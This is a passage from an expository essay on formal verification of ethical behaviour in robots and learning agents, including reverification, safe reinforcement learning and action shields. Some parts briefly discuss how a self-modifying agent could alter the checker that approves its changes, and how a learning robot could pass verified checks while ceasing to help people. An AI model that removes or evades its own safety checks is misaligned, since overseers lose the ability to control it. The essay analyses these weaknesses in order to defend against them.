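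The robot's lookahead improved only a little. A task is now a whole walk to a destination, and the layer simulates the walk to its end, but not what the robot could do afterwards. Lindner and colleagues' principles are for judging whole plans, but AJPF has not been used to check them. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, Dennis (2023) lists reasoning about sequences of actions and about several agents among the open questions.

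### Rules that change with the context

The same outcome can matter in one situation and not in another. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), give the example of a house that decides whether to switch off the lights. Having them off is worth +1 because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 in the evening, when people need to see, and 0 at night. Switching off the lights therefore totals −9 in the evening, so the house leaves them on, and +1 at night, so it switches them off.

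The agent, Juno, stores each context as a condition and a set of changes. The condition might be "night and people are awake", and the changes might alter the value placed on being able to see. In every cycle, Juno updates its beliefs, resets its values to their defaults and applies the changes for every context whose condition it believes to be true. Then it works out which actions are permissible and takes one.

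Juno can use different moral theories. One version adds up the values of the consequences, and another applies Kant's principle that nobody may be used merely as a means to someone else's end. If noisy children are disturbing a parent who wants to watch television, the first version switches on their games console to quiet them. The Kantian version leaves it off, because the children would only be a means to the parent's quiet evening. It does switch on the console if the parent is trying to wrap presents, because the children benefit from the presents.

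Users may want to edit these values themselves, and an edit that suits one context could make the house dangerous in another. Dennis and colleagues therefore used AJPF to check a safety property across all combinations of contexts and every order in which they might change:

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

D(evacuate) means that the agent has tried to evacuate the house. The property held for both versions of Juno. If a user's edit made the property fail, the counterexample would show the user what to correct.

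This is a Response property, the form that suits the inaction clause, but "eventually" again sets no deadline. The word "tried" is also a weakness. In a simplified model of such a house, where people can leave only if they can see the way out, ordering an evacuation in complete darkness would satisfy the property even though nobody could get out.

Contexts can also contradict each other. Juno requires any two contexts that could apply together to agree on the values they both change, so the designer must resolve any conflict herself. If she wants smoke to make open windows good and a burglary to make them bad, she has to write a third rule for when both happen.

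### When everyone approves the wrong rules

People still set the priorities. One safeguard is to write the rules clearly and have the people affected approve them, but this would probably have failed in a case described in *Specifying Agent Ethics*. The researchers had a smart home follow the principle of double effect, which forbids using something bad as a means to something good. Having the lights on was worth −1, because it used electricity, and people's safety was worth +10.

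When a fire broke out at night, the house would not evacuate people. They needed light to leave, so having the lights on was a means of getting them out. Because the lights had a negative value, the principle forbade the evacuation, even though its total value was +9. Each number looks reasonable, and someone asked to approve the list could easily miss the consequence, as the researchers themselves had.

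The researchers couldn't agree on a solution at first, but *Specifying Agent Ethics* leans towards treating electricity use as a separate result of having the lights on. The lights then have no negative value, and the electricity they use plays no part in helping anyone escape, so the principle permits the evacuation. The designer's description has changed, but the house, the fire and the total are the same as before.

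The paper therefore distinguishes proofs that a program follows its rules from checks that the rules give the right answer in particular scenarios. The isolated check of the consequence engine is the first kind, and checking that a house always evacuates in a fire is the second. The second kind works only where people already agree on the right answer, so it can't settle whom a robot should save when it can save only one of two people.

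*Formal Raising* (2026) proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development. It also describes two projects that use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Priya and Rao applied a temporal version of this logic to COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, and to systems that predict loan outcomes.

Ghosh and Smith's project is closer to the First Law. They classify actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and use model checking to analyse the resulting behaviour, with an uncrewed aircraft as their example. Their method allows for changing surroundings and several agents, neither of which the 2015 engine could handle. A designer can also write a duty to rescue directly as an obligatory action, though somebody still has to decide when the duty applies.

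## Keeping a verified property true while the agent learns

A proof about a robot covers only the program that somebody checked. If the robot later changes its plan because a part breaks or its surroundings change, the proof may not cover the new plan. Rechecking everything after each change may take more time than the robot has.

Gordon illustrates the danger with a change made by people. In 1991, New York's electric utilities couldn't meet demand, and AT&T tried to help by connecting its own generators to the local grid. This caused an overload, and AT&T lost power. Its regional network failed, which disrupted communications and stopped air travel across the country. Gordon expected software to make more and more of these changes.

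Before engineers release one of Gordon's Asimovian agents, they verify its original plan. The agent then makes small changes to its plan and checks the plan after each one, a step Gordon calls reverification. If the check fails, the agent either goes back to the earlier plan and tries a different change, or repairs the new plan. Most of her paper is about making reverification faster, or proving in advance that a change doesn't need it.

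### Two rovers and a lander

The agents' plans are finite-state automata, which are sets of states connected by arrows. Each arrow has a condition on what the agents do. A plan has a starting state but no final state, so the agent keeps responding to its surroundings for as long as it runs.

Gordon's example is a mission to another planet. A far rover, F, collects samples and data and delivers them to an intermediary rover, I, which takes them to the lander, L. The lander sends data to Earth. Each agent has its own small plan:

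| Agent | States | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| F | collecting, delivering | F-collect, F-deliver |
| I | receiving, delivering | I-receive, I-deliver |
| L | transmitting, pausing, receiving | L-transmit, L-pause, L-receive |

At each time step, every agent picks an action that its current state allows. It then observes what the others did and moves to its next state. In its transmitting state, for example, the lander may transmit or pause. If it transmits while rover I is receiving, it moves to its receiving state, but if rover I is delivering, it stays in its transmitting state.

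To check how the agents behave together, one of them combines the three plans into a joint plan with 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. The joint plan should satisfy two properties:

P1 = □¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit)

P2 = □(F-deliver → ◇L-receive)

P1 is an Invariance property, which keeps the lander from receiving new data while it is sending old data to Earth. P2 is a Response property, which requires the lander to receive at some point after F delivers. One run of the joint plan begins like this:

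| Step | F | I | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | collects | receives | transmits |
| 2 | delivers | receives | receives |
| 3 | delivers | receives | transmits |
| 4 | delivers | delivers | receives |

Rover I delivers only at step 4, when the lander is receiving, so these steps don't violate P1. That reception also answers all of F's deliveries so far. Gordon's model checker confirmed that every run satisfies both properties. The three plans are very small, but few readers could have worked this out by looking at them.

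P2 is weaker than it looks, because it concerns only the order of two actions and could hold even if the samples never arrived. At step 2, for example, F delivers and the lander receives at the same moment. "Eventually" includes the present, so this counts as a response, although rover I hasn't yet passed anything on.

### How an agent changes its plan

The agents learn by an evolutionary method, which makes small random changes to a plan and keeps those that work well enough. Gordon defines four basic changes, or learning operators:

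- **Delete** removes an arrow.
- **Specialize** narrows the condition on an arrow, so that fewer actions lead along it.
- **Add** creates a new arrow.
- **Generalize** widens the condition on an existing arrow, so that more actions lead along it.

Other operators first remove an action from one arrow, then add it to another arrow that starts from the same state. The agent can still take the action, but it now leads to a different state. The second arrow may already exist, or the operator may create it.

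In the two-step operator called "stay", the second arrow leads back to the state it started from. Gordon considers this operator especially useful because it lets an agent that can't move on remain where it is. For example, if rover I gets stuck at the lander, it can change its plan to stay in its delivering state for the time being.

### Why it is safe to remove behaviour

A safe learning operator is a kind of change that keeps a property true if it was true before. Gordon proves that deleting and specializing are safe for every property.

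Let L(S) be the set of all infinite sequences of actions that a plan S allows, so that S ⊨ P means P is true of everything in L(S). Suppose the agent deletes an arrow or narrows a condition, and the result is the plan S′. The change creates no arrows and widens no conditions, so S already allowed every sequence that S′ allows:

L(S′) ⊆ L(S)

P is true of everything in L(S), so it is true of everything in the subset L(S′). Therefore S′ ⊨ P. The proof works for any property and for a plan of any size.

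A deletion cannot break a Response property, even if it removes the arrow that leads to the response, because it also removes every sequence that used this arrow to get from the trigger to the response. Any sequence that remains was already in the original plan, so if it contains the trigger, it also contains a response.

Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes L-transmit from its plan. P1 and P2 still hold, so the agents don't need to check anything. Adding and generalizing, however, may allow unverified sequences that the old plan didn't. One new arrow that allows a forbidden action is enough to break an Invariance property.

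### Which moves are safe

The two-step operators remove some behaviour and add some. By Gordon's Theorem 3, such an operator preserves all Invariance properties if and only if it can't make any new state or action reachable.

An Invariance property depends on which actions can happen, regardless of their order. If the agent moves an action to an arrow that already exists, a verified Invariance property still holds, because the action was already possible from that state and the agent could already reach the state at the other end of the arrow. A new arrow, however, may lead to a part of the plan that the agent could never reach before and that the model checker therefore didn't examine.

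Response properties also depend on order. Under Theorem 4, an operator is not guaranteed to preserve them if it can create a new sequence that repeats some actions forever, because the repeated part may not contain the response. All the two-step operators can create such a sequence.

Gordon gives an example with the property P3 = □(a → ◇d), which requires every a to be followed eventually by a d. In the original plan, action b takes the agent to State 2, where action e keeps it and action a takes it to State 3. The plan satisfies P3, so any run that goes to State 3 must later include a d. The agent then applies "stay", which deletes the arrow to State 3 and lets action a keep the agent in State 2. The new plan violates P3 because it allows b followed by an endless series of a's, with no d.

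The table shows which changes are safe without reverification:

| Change | One plan: Invariance | One plan: Response | Separate plans: Invariance | Separate plans: Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, specialize | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Move an action to an existing arrow | Safe | Check | Check | Check |
| Stay | Safe | Check | Check | Check |
| Move an action to a new arrow | Check | Check | Check | Check |
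| Add, generalize | Check | Check | Check | Check |

"One plan" means a single agent or several agents that share a joint plan. "Separate plans" means that each agent changes its own plan, but the properties concern what the agents do together. A change that makes nothing new reachable in one agent's plan can still make a new joint state reachable.

For example, suppose the lander applies "stay" so that it remains in its transmitting state instead of moving to its receiving state. At step 3 of the run above, F delivers, rover I receives and the lander transmits. Rover I then moves to its delivering state, but the lander is still in its transmitting state. At the next step, rover I must deliver and the lander may transmit, which violates P1.

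### Consequences for the First Law

Gordon doesn't apply these results to the two clauses of the First Law, but her example with P3 is easy to adapt. Let *a* mean that a person is in danger and *d* mean that the robot protects that person. The robot waits in State 2 until someone is in danger, then moves to State 3, and from there it always goes on to help.

After the robot applies "stay", it keeps waiting however long the danger lasts. It can't do anything it couldn't do before, so □¬injure still holds, but □(danger → ◇protect) fails. If the designers verified only the injury clause, the robot could make only changes that are provably safe for that clause and still learn to stop helping people.

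Deleting arrows also preserves Response properties, but it can leave the agent with a useless plan. If the agent keeps deleting, it may end up with a plan that allows no infinite sequence. Every property is true of all the sequences in an empty set, so this plan satisfies both clauses of the First Law. Gordon notes that the learner must check for useless plans, but her paper doesn't include a method for this.

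A plan can have the same fault at just one state. Suppose the only arrow out of State 3 is for "protect", and the robot deletes it. Any danger now leads to a dead end. No infinite sequence can pass through a dead end, so the definition of S ⊨ P excludes every case in which somebody is in danger, and the Response property remains true. But when people do get into danger, the robot has no next step.

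Gordon assumes that the learner keeps every plan complete, meaning the agent always has a next state whatever the other agents do. This should rule out dead ends. The inaction clause depends on this assumption much more than the injury clause does, because a robot that has stopped moving is unlikely to injure anyone.

### Checking only what changed

If a change isn't known in advance to be safe, the agent has to recheck its plan, but only the part that changed and whatever depends on it. Gordon, who later published as Diana Spears, calls this incremental reverification. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), she gave the example of a plan that tells an agent to move from location 3 to location 4, where learning changes the 4 to a 6.

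In the general version, the search starts at the states the change affected and first follows only the changed action. This usually saves time, but in the worst case the change affects the whole plan and the search takes as long as a full check.

Gordon also designed two much faster checks for the generalize operator. Suppose an arrow allows the actions in a set y, and the agent wants it to allow the actions in a set z too. For an Invariance property □¬p, the check only has to confirm that z contains none of the forbidden actions in p. This takes time proportional to the number of actions in z times the number in p, regardless of the size of the plan. Gordon points out that Weld and Etzioni's planner works similarly, because it adds an action only if the action's effects don't violate a constraint.

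For a Response property □(p → ◇q), the check depends on what the arrow allowed before:

- If every action in y was a response, the plan may have relied on this arrow to answer an earlier trigger. The check accepts z only if all its actions are responses and none is a trigger.
- If some action in y was not a response, the plan can't have relied on this arrow. The check accepts z as long as it contains no trigger.

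This check never accepts a change that breaks the property, but it can reject a safe one. Suppose "protect" is the only action on an arrow, and a proposed change would let the agent call a nurse at that point instead. The check rejects the change even if the agent would always protect the person in the next step.

### How fast the checks were

Gordon tested the checks on three agents with 25 or 45 states each, which makes 15,625 or 91,125 joint states. She generated the plans at random and used five Invariance and five Response properties, with six runs for each property. After the agents generalized an arrow in their joint plan, the checks took these average times, in seconds, over 30 runs:

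| Property and check | 25 states each | 45 states each |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance, full | 0.0235 | 0.205 |
| Invariance, specialized | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| Response, full | 96.6 | 2,871 |
| Response, general incremental | 94.7 | 2,424 |
| Response, specialized | 0.000007 | 0.000006 |

On the larger plans, a full check of a Response property took about 48 minutes, while the specialized check took six millionths of a second. Gordon describes this as a half-billion-fold speedup.

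Much of that difference comes from how the full check handles violations. It continues after the first one, and each violation requires another search. On the larger plans, it found an average of 12,553 violations per run. The specialized check only accepts or rejects the change. In separate tests with a different operator, no change caused a violation, and a full check of plans of the same size took only 0.77 seconds. The specialized check would still be over 100,000 times faster than that.

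It also rejected many safe changes. On the larger plans, it rejected 73% of all changes, and Gordon reports that 50% of its predictions were false alarms. If both figures are percentages of the 30 runs, it accepted eight changes and rejected 22, 15 of which were safe.

Gordon argues that the speed makes up for much of this, because an agent can try a long series of changes in less time than one full check takes. But this helps only if one of the changes that pass is as useful as the one that was rejected. The specialized check always rejects a change that lets a trigger happen at a new point in the plan, even if a response always follows. Gordon suggests running a more general check whenever the specialized one rejects a change.

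The test plans also made the problem unusually simple. The method requires the property to hold before the agent learns, and Gordon ensured this for Response properties by leaving all triggers out of the original plans. This is like testing a rescue robot on plans in which nobody is in danger. The results measure how fast the checks run, but not how often they would reject useful changes to a plan that already includes rescues. Gordon also told Muehlhauser that the plans were tiny compared with those agents would typically use in the real world.

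### What the method leaves out

Gordon's properties are about actions, so a user can't specify "the robot never injures a patient" without first listing the actions that would injure a patient. The method also can't handle plans with probabilities or properties with deadlines.

The plan must have a finite number of states, and the agent makes one change at a time. If several agents have separate plans, they take turns learning. Gordon left open whether incremental checks would still save time if an agent made many changes at once.

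She also left out any method for repairing a plan, although repair is one of the steps in her cycle. Without one, an agent whose change fails the check can only go back and try something else. This may not be enough if the old plan no longer works, for example because a part has broken. She ends the paper by calling for more work on which properties best express Asimov's laws.

### What followed

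*Assuring the Behavior of Adaptive Agents* (Spears, 2006), a chapter in a NASA book series, continued this line of work. In an interview with Muehlhauser, Spears described three groups that had built on it. Researchers at NASA Ames worked on adaptive aircraft controllers and checked properties such as stability while the system was running. A group at SRI International began with model checking and later moved towards similar run-time checks. Schurr and colleagues at the University of Southern California studied teams of people and agents.

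By then she had become less confident in formal methods. She told Muehlhauser that she had always found them difficult to scale to complex real-world problems, and that she now preferred checking a system as it runs. She considered self-repair the most important open problem. For groups of robots, she suggested using a controller based on the laws of physics to restore a disturbed formation automatically, and a separate monitor to provide strict guarantees where necessary.

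AI safety writers saw her work as a possible starting point for much more capable systems. MIRI's *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* lists incremental reverification among the techniques researchers should extend to complex, adaptive programs. It also warns that a formal proof is only strong probabilistic evidence of safety, because its assumptions are uncertain.

MIRI was particularly concerned about agents that can modify all of their own software, including the part that approves modifications. Gordon's agents change their plans but not the model checker. An agent that could also change the checker might remove the safeguard her method relies on. MIRI reports that simple mathematical models of such agents run into paradoxes of self-reference.

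### Proofs for agents that learn from rewards

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) extended a safety proof to an agent that learns by trial and error. They start with a verified controller that leaves some choices open. In their example, a car follows another and must not hit it. The controller may always widen the gap, but it may narrow it only if the car would still have room to avoid a collision. The proof covers every choice that these rules allow, and the agent learns which of them earns the most reward.

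This is safe for the same reason as deleting an arrow. The verified controller already allowed the learned behaviour, so that behaviour needs no new proof. Unlike Gordon's automata, the model includes equations for how the cars move, and the property is about the distance between them rather than the names of actions.

Two monitors connect the proof to the running system. One removes any action that the verified controller wouldn't allow, and the other checks whether what just happened matches the equations. If it doesn't, the proof no longer applies, and the agent may try any action.

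Fulton and Platzer tested this in simulation. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned controllers from each of 12,848 starting points where a safe choice existed:

| Learner | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the verified controller | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without it | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

Consistent with the proof, the protected car never crashed, but it fell behind the car ahead in 96% of cases. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the unprotected car, but their figures show the opposite. The safety property doesn't require the car to keep up, just as the injury clause doesn't require a robot to help anyone.

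In another test, the simulated cars had a 5% chance of a sudden shift in position, which the model didn't include. The protected car crashed from five starting points after the same amount of training. With a 50% chance of a shift, rewarding the agent for getting back to a situation the model described reduced the number of crashes from 41 to 34.

### When the model itself may be wrong

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this weakness by giving the agent several models. They introduced verification-preserving model updates, which change the equations and control program and produce a proof that the new version is safe. Engineers use these updates to prepare a set of possible models, each with its own proof. They do most of this before releasing the system, because updating models and proofs takes a lot of computation.

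While it runs, the agent takes only actions that are safe under every model still in the set. It discards any model that doesn't match what the agent observes. In one version of the method, the agent deliberately chooses actions that help rule out models.

Suppose a hospital robot doesn't know whether the floor is wet. It can brake at 2 m/s² on a dry floor but only 0.5 m/s² on a wet one. To stop within 1 metre, it must travel at no more than 2 m/s if the floor is dry and 1 m/s if it is wet. It therefore starts at 1 m/s and tests its brakes. If it stops in 25 centimetres, it can discard the wet-floor model and speed up. But if somebody later spills water, the robot will no longer have the wet-floor model it needs.

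Gordon's agents change their plans while the properties stay the same, and she doesn't model the physical world. Fulton and Platzer's agent can also adapt to surroundings that its designers weren't sure about, as long as one of the prepared models is accurate and at least one action is safe under all the remaining models. There may be no such action when many models disagree.

### Shields and large neural networks

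Another approach is to put a shield around the learning agent. According to Fulton and Platzer, Alshiekh and colleagues build a monitor from a temporal-logic specification and a simplified model of the environment, and use it to limit the agent's actions. Jansen and colleagues extended this by letting the limits adapt when data from the running system suggest they are too strict for the agent to progress towards its goal.

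An adaptive shield could help a robot that would otherwise stand still because no action is safe enough. But loosening a limit, like generalizing an arrow in one of Gordon's plans, allows behaviour that was ruled out before, and the earlier proof doesn't cover that behaviour. Somebody must either verify the looser limit or accept a weaker guarantee.

Shields are especially useful for neural networks, because Gordon's operators don't carry over to them. When an agent deletes an arrow from an automaton, the rest of the plan stays the same. But a single training step can adjust many of a network's weights and change its response to almost any input, so an incremental check has no unchanged part to skip.

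Researchers can also try to verify a trained deep neural network directly, using a tool such as Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017. Fulton and Platzer cite Reluplex but note that analysing a finished network isn't enough if the system must also behave safely while it is learning. The network would also have to be checked again after any further training, which is a much bigger task for a model with billions of weights than for a small controller.

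When a robot runs on a large neural network, most of what engineers can prove is about the program that filters the network's actions. One such program is the Safety Chip by Yang and colleagues, a monitor whose rules remain valid if engineers retrain or replace the robot's language model. But the monitor may rely on another neural network for information about the robot's surroundings.

A filter that only blocks actions can't enforce the inaction clause, because it has nothing to block if the network always outputs "stand still." To enforce the clause, the filter would need a verified rescue plan of its own and a way to take control of the robot in time.
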